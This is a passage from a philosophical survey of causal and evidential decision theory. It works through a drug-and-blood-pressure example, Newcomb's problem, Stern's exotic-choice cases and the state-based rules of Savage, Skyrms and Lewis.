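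In a separate paper, *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, the same team (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2018) tell the agent to choose the act that makes the desired outcome most probable under intervention. Their rule agrees with the interventional rule only if the agent does not care about the act itself. If the drug raised the chance of recovery from 0.55 to 0.58, the agent would take it under their rule, although taking it would be worth 53 and refusing it 55. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent using causal information in this way will eventually earn as much as one using a method known to find the best act.

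They leave the case of an agent that has neither a graph nor probabilities to future work. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) addresses that case by giving the agent a probability distribution over candidate graphs.

Knowing the graph is also not always enough. Suppose the patient is sure that blood pressure is a confounder but nobody recorded it. The records then show only that 290 of the 500 people who took the drug recovered, as did 350 of the 500 who didn't take it. If everyone had taken the drug, the 290 would still have recovered, and between none and all of the 500 others would have too. P(Y | do(take)) is therefore between 0.29 and 0.79, and by the same reasoning P(Y | do(refuse)) is between 0.35 and 0.85. Taking the drug is worth between 24 and 74 and refusing it between 35 and 85, so the patient can't tell which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states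 that with an unmeasured common cause, the data are compatible with any probability of recovery under intervention, which is slightly too strong because the data rule out probabilities outside these ranges.

### Randomising the act

An agent that can experiment can avoid all of this. Suppose each patient in a large group tosses a coin and takes the drug if it lands heads. The toss is unrelated to blood pressure, diet or anything else that affects recovery, so in the long run any difference in recovery between those who take the drug and those who don't is due to the drug. The recovery rate among those who take it is P(Y | do(take)), and the agent can measure it without knowing that blood pressure affects recovery, or even that blood pressure exists.

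If 1,000 patients did this, about 500 would take the drug. On the graph in which blood pressure influences drug-taking, around 350 of them would recover, compared with 275 of those who went without. On the graph in which the drug raises blood pressure, the figures would be 290 and 350. The patient could therefore learn both probabilities from the experiment, as well as which graph is wrong. A much smaller trial would usually be enough to identify the wrong graph. On the first graph, the drug raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, and on the second it lowers the rate by 12. With 100 patients in each group, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about 7 points, so the two predictions are about four standard errors apart.

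Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, illustrates what this requires with his own choice of whether to take aspirin for a headache. He would gather people who resemble him in every way that matters to headaches and then assign the treatments at random. Randomising makes the two groups comparable with each other, but their similarity to Dawid depends on how they were recruited, and clinical trials often have recruitment rules that would exclude the person who later has to choose.

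The drug patient does not have to be exactly like the people in the trial. Suppose the patient is frailer and 10 points less likely to recover, with or without the drug. Their chances are then 0.60 with it and 0.45 without it, and taking the drug is still better, by 55 units to 45. But the patient has to judge that frailty lowers their chance of recovery by the same amount in both cases. If the drug is useless or dangerous for frail people, the trial gives the wrong answer for them.

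The experiment also assumes that the coin affects recovery only through the drug. This fails if seeing heads cheers patients up and so helps them recover. People must also follow the treatment the coin assigns. If those with high blood pressure take the drug even after tails, the original confounding returns. An agent that experiments on itself rather than on a group must face the same decision many times, with no lasting effects from one occasion to the next. This may be true of someone with recurrent headaches, but it isn't true of someone deciding whether to have an operation.

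Even when randomising is possible, it can harm the people in the trial. If the drug is the better option, each patient assigned to the other option loses 10 units on average, so a trial with 100 people in each group leads to a total loss of about 1,000 units. That loss is justified if many later patients will use the result, but randomising makes no sense for a person who will make the choice only once.

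An agent that randomises therefore doesn't need a graph of the rest of the world, but it does need to believe that the coin is unconnected with the other causes of recovery and that the drug will have the same effect again as it had in the trial. These causal beliefs are usually much easier to defend than a belief about what causes high blood pressure.

An agent with only past records needs some other reason to treat them as a guide to its own acts. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) start with a bare model that maps each act to a distribution over outcomes, and ask what would justify treating acts as interventions. One sufficient condition is that the outcome responds to an act in the same way, and independently, on every occasion, but they consider this implausible in many cases. Their alternative starts with an assumption they call precedent,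 that whatever the agent can do, someone has already done, and the results are on record. To justify treating acts as interventions, they add an independence observed in the data and the assumption that the mechanisms in a causal system are independent of one another. This last assumption is itself causal, though very general.

### How detailed the model has to be

So far the patient has used a graph and some probabilities. A structural model would also give them an equation for recovery. The equation's background term is like a spinner that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial from 0 to 1. The patient recovers if the spinner stops below 0.70 with the drug, or below 0.55 without the drug.

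Averaged over the whole dial, these equations give recovery probabilities of 0.70 and 0.55 and values of 65 and 55, as before. Suppose the patient simplifies the calculation by replacing the spinner with its mean position, 0.5. At 0.5 they recover either way, so taking the drug is worth 95 and refusing it is worth 100, and the calculation wrongly favors refusing. The error comes from using the mean, so it doesn't show that interventional probabilities fail where structural equations succeed. Recovery changes abruptly at certain points on the dial, so the outcome at the mean position differs from the average outcome over the whole dial. An agent that keeps the full distribution gets the right answer with either structural equations or P(y | do(a)).

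Unlike the probabilities, the equations specify what would have happened to the same person under the other option. The table shows two structural models of the drug that both fit the recovery rates in each blood-pressure group.

| How the patient would respond | Share on model 1 | Share on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0.15 | 0.35 |
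| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 0.20 |
| Does not recover either way | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Recovery rate with the drug** | **0.70** | **0.70** |
| **Recovery rate without the drug** | **0.55** | **0.55** |

The drug never prevents anyone from recovering in model 1, but it prevents one person in five from recovering in model 2. A randomised trial of any size would give the same results on both, since it measures only the two recovery rates. Dawid warns that it is easy to write down a structural model and then draw conclusions from it that no data could support. He would keep only the conclusions that depend on the recovery rates under each treatment.

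Those rates are enough for the patient's choice, and both models give 65 and 55. The difference between the models would matter only if the patient's utilities were different. Someone who thought it much worse to fail to recover because of the drug than for any other reason might subtract another 60 for that outcome. Taking the drug would then still be worth 65 on model 1 but only 53 on model 2, so this patient would have to choose between the models, and recovery rates would give no evidence for either one over the other.

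### Sjölander's personal decision theory

Sjölander thinks agents should use the extra detail. In his framework, an agent is one setting of all the background terms in a structural model, and a population is a distribution over such settings. He defines causal decision theory as choosing the act with the best average result across the population. He argues that an agent has little reason to care about that average, so he proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility for itself, according to its model of itself.

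To compare the theories, he imagines a policy-maker who can get everyone to follow one of them, perhaps through education, and asks which would produce the highest average utility. He makes two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct models of whatever their theory tells them to consider. The second is that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads them to choose. He then proves three theorems:

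- If the agents' models are correct, everyone who follows evidential decision theory chooses the same act, and so does everyone who follows causal decision theory.
- Given both assumptions, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory on which everyone acts alike, including evidential decision theory.
- Given both assumptions, personal decision theory does at least as well as any theory whatsoever.

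In his smoking example, 60 per cent of people would be well off only if they smoked and 40 per cent only if they did not. Everyone smokes under causal decision theory, so 60 per cent are well off, whereas under personal decision theory each person does what suits them and everyone is well off.

The third theorem has a very short proof, because if each agent gets the best result available to it, no other arrangement can have a higher average. But the theorem relies on a very strong assumption. A correct model for a follower of causal decision theory gets the population averages right, while one for a follower of personal decision theory gives the exact result of each act for that person. The theorem therefore compares agents who know the averages with agents who know how each act would turn out for them, so it is not surprising that the second group does better.

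In the drug example, if every patient knew how they would respond, those who recover only with the drug would take it and everyone else would refuse. The average value would be 69.25 on model 1 and 88.25 on model 2, compared with 65 if everyone took the drug. But no trial could tell patients which of the four groups they belonged to. A patient with no such information must set their credence in each response to its share of the population, which makes their own expected utilities 65 and 55, the same as under the interventional rule. Partial information, such as a blood-pressure reading, should change these numbers, but a causal decision theorist can also account for it by using the probability of recovery under intervention for people with that reading. Sjölander suspects that some earlier writers meant causal decision theory in this personal sense. If so, his theory is a clearer version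 of theirs with a strong assumption about knowledge added.

In Newcomb's problem, the second assumption can fail. The predictor may be able to detect which theory an agent follows, and the theory then affects how much money is in the closed box as well as which boxes the agent takes. Causal and personal decision theory both recommend taking two boxes, while evidential decision theory recommends taking one if the predictor is accurate enough. Sjölander shows that the policy-maker should prefer causal to evidential decision theory only if switching from evidential to causal raises the probability of an unfavourable prediction by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is a tenth of a percentage point for a thousand dollars and a million. To apply this result, the policy-maker would have to estimate another causal effect, that of teaching people a theory on what the predictor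 expects of them.

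## Whether a choice counts as an intervention

The recovery rates of 0.70 and 0.55 describe what happens when something like a coin toss decides who takes the drug. For a patient who reads the records before choosing, the rates apply only if the choice is as unrelated to their blood pressure as a coin toss would be. The choice can be related to their blood pressure even if they don't know what it is. Suppose high blood pressure causes headaches, and people with headaches are more inclined to take drugs. The patient's inclination to take the drug is then a sign of high blood pressure, as it was for the patients in the records.

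In causal modelling, an intervention on an act works like the switch F. It can set the act to any of its values, nothing else in the graph affects it, and it affects the rest of the graph only through the act. It can have causes outside the graph. The patient's decision could be the inevitable result of the figures they read and how they do arithmetic, and still be an intervention, as long as these had no connection with blood pressure or recovery.

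### Newcomb's problem

The choice is much harder to see as an intervention in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the box and a visible $1,000. The box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

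Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, arrives at a graph by elimination. The act and the prediction are correlated, so either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The prediction came first, so the act did not cause it, and the predictor foresees what people do without controlling it. That leaves a common cause, such as the agent's earlier disposition. Let C stand for the disposition, A for the act and M for whether the million is in the box. The graph then has the arrows C → A and C → M, and the agent's winnings depend on A and M. (Spohn, who thinks the decision comes before the prediction, draws it differently.)

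Under the evidential rule, taking one box is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000, or $950,000. Taking both is worth 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000, or $51,000. The interventional rule cuts the arrow from C to A, so the probability of the million is the same number q for both acts. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so the agent should take both.

### One rule and two views of choice

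Most writers treat this as a clash between two rules. Glymour and Meek argue that the two camps could share a single rule and disagree only about what kind of event a choice is. The causal case for taking both boxes would then go like this:

1. An agent should maximise conditional expected utility, which is what the evidential rule requires.
2. A genuine choice is an intervention, so the agent should condition on the intervention and not on the act itself.
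3. By the causal Markov condition, an intervention is independent of everything it does not affect.
4. The intervention does not affect the prediction, so the million is equally probable whichever intervention the agent makes, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

Adding the intervention I to the graph, with an arrow I → A, shows why the independence holds. The only path from I to the million is I → A ← C → M. Two arrows meet at A, so the path carries no correlation unless someone knows what the act is. An onlooker who sees the agent take one box is conditioning on A, and so should still expect the million to be there.

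Glymour and Meek do not say which camp is right, but Pearl thinks agents should always regard themselves as intervening.

The premise that everyone maximises conditional expected utility requires agents to give their possible interventions positive probabilities, and Levi thinks a deliberating agent should have no such credences. Like the switch F, the intervention variable needs an idle setting. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that Glymour and Meek treat the idle setting as the actual one and the others as hypothetical. An agent who did this would give every intervention a probability of zero, which rules out ordinary conditioning. It would instead be asking what would be likely if it did something it has ruled out, which is closer to the older causal theories than to the evidential one.

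Hitchcock built on their argument in what he calls causal decision metatheory. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes this as using a causal model to state both the assumed causal structure of a decision problem and the question someone is asking about it. In Newcomb's problem, someone who asks whether people who take one box tend to be rich should keep the arrow from C to A, while someone who asks whether they would be richer if they took one box should cut it. Both can be right, and the method keeps them from mistaking their different questions for a disagreement. However, an agent facing the boxes still has to decide which question it should be asking.

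### Where the predictor's mistakes come from

Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that there may be no intervention for the agent to make. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent's disposition fully determines how many boxes it takes, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it has imperfect evidence of the disposition. The act then has no other cause that could set it independently of the disposition. Schwarz thinks the agent still has a real choice, although it lacks the strong kind of free will that would let it act against everything that shaped it. He adds that robots face decisions too, though hardly anyone thinks they have that kind of freedom.

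This agent is not unusual, because on Sjölander's definitions an agent's decision theory and subjective model together determine its act. A predictor that knew both would know everything that determines what the agent does, so Schwarz's objection is hardest to avoid for an agent that follows a rule without error.

Schwarz also objects that an intervention can occur without the agent bringing it about. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the muscles sometimes make people take a different number of boxes than they were disposed to take. The fluctuations are independent of C, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. But the agent has no control over them, and it would be odd to choose by asking what to expect if one's arm twitched towards a single box.

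Stern describes other predictors that raise the same difficulty. One makes mistakes only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. Another is 95 per cent accurate as a basic fact about the world, so every act has a 5 per cent chance of not matching the prediction, and the agent can do nothing to change that chance. The table lists these cases alongside Schwarz's and one in which the agent can intervene.

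| Why the predictor is wrong 5 per cent of the time | Is there an intervention on the act? |
|---|---|
| It has imperfect evidence of a disposition that fully determines the act | No |
| Changes in air pressure disturb it | No |
| Every act has an irreducible 5 per cent chance of not matching | No |
| Random muscle fluctuations sometimes override the disposition | Yes, but the agent does not control it |
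| The agent's reasoning sometimes overrides the disposition | Yes, and the agent controls it |

All five predictors could have the same track record, so an agent that knows only the track record cannot tell whether it can intervene. It also needs to know what causes the predictor's mistakes.

Schwarz and Stern draw different conclusions from such cases. In his dissertation, Stern holds that an agent who is certain that it cannot intervene should follow the evidential rule and take one box. Schwarz thinks the agent can reach the causal recommendation without interventions, by treating "the million is there" and "the box is empty" as two dependency hypotheses. Wu (2020), in *Structural Decision Theory*, also wants to keep using causal models for decision problems that are not suited to analysis in terms of interventions.

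A simpler way to keep the interventional rule is to give up the premise about conditional expected utility. We can delete the factor P(a | c) from the formula even if no event in the world would have the same effect. The deletion gives a definite answer, q for both acts, even when the disposition fully determines the act. Schwarz's objections therefore count against conditioning on an intervention as an event, but they do not make P(y | do(a)) meaningless. They do leave the agent with no obvious reason to use it, because the calculation describes someone whose act is independent of their disposition, and this agent knows that its own disposition determines its act.

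Ordinary choices can fail to be interventions even when no predictor is involved. Johnston and colleagues imagine a novelist who has sales records for many books and wants to know whether science fiction or romance would sell better. The bookseller assigned the genres in the records. Suppose the novelist has a correct model of how genre affects sales, and it predicts higher sales for romance. Deciding to write a romance is still not the same as setting the genre to romance, because a writer who has only written science fiction may produce a bad romance. The novelist could also write pure science fiction and get the bookseller's software to label it romance, but nobody would expect the model to predict that book's sales.

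### Setting aside choices that are not genuine

Defenders of the interventional rule can accept that the agent in Newcomb's problem is probably not intervening. In their reply, as Stern sets it out, a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model, and standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. An agent that thinks it is probably not intervening should therefore think it is probably not making a genuine choice. It should ignore the possibility that its choice is not genuine and decide what to do in case it is. On this view, the agent takes both boxes even if it is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw this.

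Stern takes up the philosopher Michael Dummett's answer to a similar argument. Someone who cannot make up their mind about the boxes still has to decide, and the thought that the predictor already knows what they will do doesn't help them. Deciding would be pointless only if they believed they would end up with the same boxes whatever they decided. As long as they do not know what they will do, and believe they will do whatever they decide, deciding rules out one of two possibilities that were open as far as they knew.

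Dummett's answer makes it hard to deny that such people have a decision to make. But a causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that only the decision's effects matter, so the answer doesn't show that these people should take one box.

The reply also faces an objection outside Newcomb's problem. In an example of Andy Egan's, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.01 to being a psychopath, and values a world without psychopaths at 10 and its own death at −100. Under the interventional rule, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9, and not pressing is worth 0. But if only psychopaths press the button, anyone who presses it dies. Most philosophers think the agent should not press the button. A defender of the reply has to say that the agent should press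 it, on the grounds that the choice was not genuine in the cases where the agent dies.

### Evidence about the act's effects

An agent that is certain it is intervening can still face a problem if it knows something about the effects of its act. The Markov condition makes an intervention independent of what it does not affect, but only if the agent has learned nothing about variables further down the graph. Stern calls a choice "exotic" when the agent has such evidence.

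In his main example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking in pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous to the baby. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant. The graph is I → S → W ← G, where I is her intervention, S is smoking, W is the baby's weight and G is the genetic condition.

Stern gives no numbers, but suppose 100 babies in every 1,000 have the condition and 90 of those 100 are underweight whether or not their mothers smoke. Of the 900 without it, 360 would be underweight if their mothers smoked and 90 if they didn't.

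| | Underweight, with the condition | Underweight, without it | Share of underweight babies with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all the mothers smoked | 90 | 360 | 20 per cent |
| If none of them smoked | 90 | 90 | 50 per cent |

Suppose the condition has a utility of −100 and the unpleasantness of smoking a utility of −5, ignoring smoking's other harms. Given the oracle's news, intervening to smoke has an expected utility of −0.2 × 100 − 5, or −25, and intervening not to smoke has one of −50. An agent that follows Glymour and Meek's recipe should therefore take up smoking. But smoking does not affect the baby's genes, and 100 babies in 1,000 have the condition either way. Smoking would only provide a harmless explanation for the low weight. In real statistics, too, underweight babies of smokers die less often than underweight babies of non-smokers.

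Hitchcock's way of handling foreknowledge does not remove the problem. He has the agent first cut the arrows into its act and then take the evidence into account. In an example Stern uses, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle has told someone that their lungs will blacken. Hitchcock's method gives the sensible result that smoking no longer affects their chance of cancer. But it also produces the 20 and 50 per cent figures in the birthweight case, because the evidence there concerns a variable where two arrows meet. Reversing the order would help the pregnant woman, since her credence in the condition would then be the same for both acts. In the lung example, though, it would treat the blackening as something the smoker could still avoid.

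Stern's solution is for the agent to reason as if an intervention were causing the outcome the oracle predicted. The pregnant woman would suppose that an outside cause will make her baby underweight, regardless of what she does or what genes the baby has. The probability of the condition is then 0.1 for both acts, so smoking is worth −15 and not smoking is worth −10.

This gives the causal recommendation but loses some accuracy. The oracle said only that the baby would be underweight, not why. Someone who hears this should think the condition more likely than before, since it is one of the main causes of low birth weight. Stern accepts that the woman should not actually believe in the outside cause, and intends her to suppose it only while deliberating. He justifies the supposition with Frank Ramsey's idea that people who are deciding must treat their choice as irrelevant to whatever they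 regard as settled. He also admits that this may be the start of an argument against causal decision theory, because an agent that uses his method no longer updates on exactly what it has learned.

Such evidence can come from a medical test as well as from an oracle. Someone might use a medical study's causal graph, which places the state of the lungs after smoking, and then learn from a test that their own lungs are already black and will stay black. The graph has no variable for the current state of their lungs, so they can only enter the result at the variable that comes after the act. Stern's method is right here even as a matter of belief, because something other than the coming decision blackened the lungs. An agent that builds its model from other people's records could easily face this problem.

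### Requiring even chances

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern adds a condition he calls Chance Indifference to the idea of a genuine choice. A choice is genuine only if every option has the same objective chance, so that nothing has pushed the agent towards one of them. With two options, each must have a chance of 0.5.

The condition explains what goes wrong in the birthweight case. Suppose the chance that the woman will smoke is 0.5 before the oracle speaks. Her baby would be underweight with probability 0.45 if she smoked and 0.18 if she did not. Once it is certain that the baby will be underweight, the chance that she will smoke rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.18), or about 0.71. Because the news has made smoking more likely, she no longer has a genuine choice unless she treats the news as the effect of an outside cause. Chance Indifference is therefore a reason to update as Stern does.

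It also deals with another gap in Glymour and Meek's argument. An agent unsure which of several causal models is true can find its act correlated with things that the act doesn't affect in any of them. This correlation disappears if every model gives the act the same chance, because performing the act is then no evidence for one model over another.

A weaker condition, Chance Transparency, would be enough for that purpose. It requires only that the agent be certain of the chances of its options, whatever those chances are. But it doesn't help the pregnant woman, because she could be certain that her chance of smoking is now 0.71. It also conflicts with Levi's view, since an agent that knows the chance of its own act and believes accordingly has a credence about what it will do.

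Requiring even chances is demanding, because upbringing, temperament and habit make most people more likely to choose some things than others. Someone who has refused medicine all their life may have a 90 per cent chance of refusing the drug. Under the condition they have no genuine choice, though they seem to need advice as much as anyone. A defender of the condition can tell them to decide as if the chances were even, but that is advice for a situation they know they are not in. Exactly equal chances would also be a strange coincidence, so the condition may leave hardly any genuine choices.

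Stern argues that an agent who maximises conditional expected utility needs something like the condition to get the causal recommendation every time, but he does not claim that the condition is true. He thinks it may well be naive about human action, and if it is, he would count that as an argument against the causal recommendations.

### Acting in doubt

An agent may be unsure whether it is intervening. Stern discusses this case in his dissertation and in *Decision and Intervention* (2019). An obvious approach is to calculate each act's value under both rules and average the two, weighting the interventional value by the agent's credence that it is intervening.

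For the drug patient, let c be the credence that their decision is unconnected with their blood pressure, and suppose that otherwise the connection is as strong as it was in the records. Taking the drug is worth 65c + 53(1 − c) and refusing it 55c + 70(1 − c), so taking it is better if c is above 17/27, or about 0.63. In Newcomb's problem, by the same method, taking both boxes is better only if the agent's credence that it is intervening is above 899/900, because the possible loss is much larger relative to the possible gain.

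However, the averaging double-counts the chance that the agent is intervening. Stern imagines 100 people facing the boxes, ten of whom have free will without knowing it. The predictor is always right about the other 90 and right half the time about these ten, so it is right 95 per cent of the time overall. With the averaging method, someone with a credence of 0.1 in being one of the ten would find taking one box better by $809,000. But the 95 per cent already includes the ten. If the agent instead uses the predictor's perfect record with the other 90 for the case where it is not intervening, the difference is $899,000. The correction does not change what the agent should do here, but it could if the options were closer in value.

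Stern's own objection is that there is more than one way of failing to intervene. In his example, a girl named Moriah wants to dye her skin yellow to look like a zombie for Halloween. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue. In children, an obsession with Halloween causes both yellowish skin and unpopularity at school. Moriah is sure iron has nothing to do with her wish to dye her skin, but she suspects she may be obsessed. If she uses the average, the link between yellow skin and fatigue counts against the dye, although she knows the link has no bearing on her.

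To fix this, Stern adds the agent's intention to the graph as a separate variable and asks which causes might affect it. Moriah would consider one graph in which the obsession influences her intention and another in which no variable does. She would calculate the value of her options conditional on the intention in each graph, then average the results, weighted by her credence in each graph. No graph she takes seriously has an arrow from iron deficiency to her intention, so fatigue drops out of the calculation.

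This approach has an unpopular consequence. The statistician R. A. Fisher once suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking might not cause the cancer. Nearly all philosophers agree that if this were true, people who enjoyed smoking would have no reason to stop. On Stern's approach, they might have a reason if they suspect that the gene influences their intention to smoke. He thinks the common intuition comes from a habit of seeing one's own decisions as interventions. In Egan's case, the danger of being a psychopath matters even to someone who assumes that they are intervening, which may lead them to question that assumption. A smoker who assumes the same would prefer to smoke with or without the gene, and so has no similar reason to question it. This may explain people's opinions, but a causal decision theorist could accept the explanation and still think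 that smoking is the right choice.

For the drug patient, Stern's approach and the simple average agree, because blood pressure is the only confounder. Both require the patient to judge how likely it is that their blood pressure has influenced their intention. If they started with no preference and decided by working through the hospital's figures, they can reasonably put c well above 0.63. If they have had headaches all week and wanted the drug before seeing the figures, c should be lower, and refusing the drug may be the better choice.

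## Deciding with states instead of a causal model

An agent that doubts it is intervening, or has no graph to put its act in, may prefer the traditional table of acts and states, which does without the do-operator. The agent lists states that its act cannot affect and gives each one a credence. It then works out the utility of each act in each state, and averages those utilities with the credences as weights:

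U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(A, S), summed over states S.

This state-based rule uses no causal arrows and no probability of an outcome given an act. Any causal judgements the agent makes must be in the list of states or in the credences.

### Savage's omelette

The standard form of the procedure comes from Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*. He defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has a bowl of five good eggs and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two states give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five wasted eggs.

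The cook may not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Savage deals with this by adding states. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelette, which makes four states. He thinks the same method works for any doubt about consequences. Whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette is a causal question, so Savage's states can include causal hypotheses as well as facts about the egg.

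### Blood pressure as the state

The obvious states for the drug patient are high and normal blood pressure, assuming that the drug does not affect it. Neither state settles whether the patient recovers, so the table has no single consequence to put in each cell. Skyrms's version of causal decision theory allows for this with a second average inside the first:

U(A) = Σ P(K) · [Σ P(C | K, A) · u(C, K, A)].

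Here K fully specifies the factors the agent cannot influence, and C describes factors it may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result the act's K-expectation.

The inner average gives the values already found for taking and refusing the drug in each group: 45 and 30 with high blood pressure, 85 and 80 with normal. With a credence of 0.5 in each state, the K-expectations are

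0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 85 = 65 for taking the drug, and

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 80 = 55 for refusing it.

These are the values the graph gave, because adjusting for blood pressure uses the same weights.

The inner average uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so the result is correct only if the states separate the drug's effect from misleading correlations. Suppose the patient used a single state, "the world is as it is". No act can affect that state, but the outer average would then change nothing, and the inner average would give 53 and 70, the same values as the evidential rule. Hitchcock, in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation*, points out that theories that define causation in terms of probabilities face the same difficulty. Both kinds of theory remove misleading correlations by conditioning on a carefully chosen set of alternatives.

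Finer states do not always help. In the earlier case where worry and diet both raise blood pressure, the drug does not affect blood pressure, yet the recovery rates within each blood-pressure group are misleading. A patient who used blood pressure as the state would get values of 65 and 55, when the correct values were 53 and 70. Skyrms avoids this by requiring K to cover every causally relevant factor outside the agent's influence, which the patient can do only by knowing what those factors are.

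### Four ways to respond to the drug

The patient could instead use the four response types as states, since each settles whether the patient recovers under either act.

| State | Value of taking the drug | Value of refusing it | Credence allowed by the recovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers regardless | 95 | 100 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Recovers only if treated | 95 | 0 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Recovers only if untreated | −5 | 100 | 0 to 0.20 |
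| Never recovers | −5 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

The credences have ranges because the recovery rates fit more than one set of shares. The two structural models compared earlier lie at the ends of those ranges. The patient knows that the share who recover regardless and the share who recover only if treated add up to 0.70, and that the share who recover regardless and the share who recover only if untreated add up to 0.55. The share who recover only if treated is therefore 0.15 larger than the share who recover only if untreated, so it is at least 0.15.

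The upper limit comes from the blood-pressure groups. In the normal group, 10 per cent of people fail to recover with the drug, so at most 10 per cent recover only if untreated. In the high group, 30 per cent recover without the drug, so at most 30 per cent are of that type. The two limits average 0.20, so the share for "only if treated" can be at most 0.35.

The decision is the same wherever the true share lies in this range. Taking the drug leads to recovery in the first two states, whose combined credence is 0.70, so it is worth 0.70 × 95 − 0.30 × 5 = 65. Refusing it leads to recovery in states whose combined credence is 0.55, so it is worth 55. If the patient raises their credence in "only if treated", they must raise their credence in "only if untreated" by the same amount, and the two changes cancel out.

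### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

These four states are simple examples of what Lewis called dependency hypotheses. His rule, which Joyce's formula for the value of an act follows, is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over dependency hypotheses K.

With two acts and two outcomes there are 2 × 2 = 4 hypotheses. Lewis's example is a cat that he could brush, stroke or leave alone, and that might purr loudly, softly or not at all, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Only the whole pattern of conditionals, one for each act, expresses causal dependence. "I would recover without the drug" is true both of someone who recovers regardless and of someone who recovers only if untreated, but the drug prevents recovery only in the second case.

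Lewis did not think there was always a fact about which outcome an act would have. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* uses a bet to illustrate the problem. The bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If the coin is truly chancy, it may be true neither that the agent would win nor that the agent would lose. An agent with zero credence in both claims would calculate that the bet was worth nothing, and so no worse than declining. Lewis therefore let a dependency hypothesis specify the chance of each outcome under each act.

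In the drug example, one such hypothesis gives the patient a 0.5 chance of recovery with the drug and 0.3 without it, and the other gives chances of 0.9 and 0.8. These hypotheses match the two blood-pressure groups, so both of the patient's calculations follow Lewis's rule. Gallow proves a general result that explains why the two calculations agree. Suppose an agent has two lists of hypotheses, one of which subdivides the other, and every hypothesis on either list fixes the chances of the outcomes for each act. Then both lists give the same expected utilities, as long as the agent has no special information about the future, such as an oracle's prediction.

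The same result implies that Skyrms's rule and Lewis's usually agree. Skyrms avoided stating his hypotheses as claims about what would happen if the agent acted a certain way, because he thought such claims were ambiguous in ordinary English. Gallow considers this a disagreement about which notion to define in terms of the other, and reports that Skyrms accepted a version of his own theory stated in Lewis's terms.

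An agent cannot influence which dependency hypothesis is true. Lewis's argument for this, which Stern reproduces, is that if the agent could, there would be a fuller hypothesis that included this influence and was true whatever the agent did. That fuller hypothesis would be the real dependency hypothesis. Similarly, if the drug harms the patient by raising their blood pressure, the type "recovers only if untreated" already includes that harm, so taking the drug does not change the patient's type.

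The patient can therefore list the four response types without knowing anything about causes, by pairing each act with each outcome. But to assign credences to these states, the patient needs a view on the direction of causation between the drug and blood pressure. If the drug raises blood pressure, the shares of patients who recover with and without it are 0.58 and 0.70, and the same four states give values of 53 for taking it and 70 for not taking it.

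They must also use the same overall credence in each state, whichever act they are considering. Suppose blood pressure influences who takes the drug, and the drug never prevents recovery. Then 42 per cent of the people in the records who took the drug would not have recovered with or without it, compared with 18 per cent of those who did not take it. A patient who weighted the states by these figures would get the evidential values of 53 and 70 again.

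### States that the act affects

The patient might use "recovers" and "does not recover" as the states, because they want to know whether they will recover. If they recover, taking the drug is worth 95 and refusing it is worth 100. If they don't, taking it is worth −5 and refusing it is worth 0. Refusing is better by 5 in both states, so it seems the better choice however likely recovery is.

A student who concludes that studying is wasted effort makes the same error. The argument would also count against any treatment with a drawback, even one that always worked. The argument relies on the credence in each state being the same for both acts, which is not the case when the act affects the state.

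The obvious remedy is to require states that are independent of the act, but "independent" has more than one meaning. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the student's table to separate the two main theories on this point. The evidential rule results from requiring that the act be no evidence about the state, and the causal rule from requiring that the act have no effect on it.

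Stern shows that an agent cannot reliably find suitable states by checking which variables are uncorrelated with its act. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer, and a genetic condition makes people more likely to smoke but less likely to get cancer. If the two influences balance exactly, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. Someone who used "gets cancer" and "does not get cancer" as states because they were uncorrelated with smoking would conclude that they should smoke if they enjoy it, even though smoking causes cancer.

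The drug example can produce the same result. Suppose two thirds of the patients with high blood pressure had taken the drug, along with one third of the others. The recovery rate would then be about 63 per cent both among those who took the drug and among those who didn't. Recovery would look independent of the drug, so the argument for refusing would seem safe. But the rates within each blood-pressure group would be unchanged, and so would the correct values of 65 and 55.

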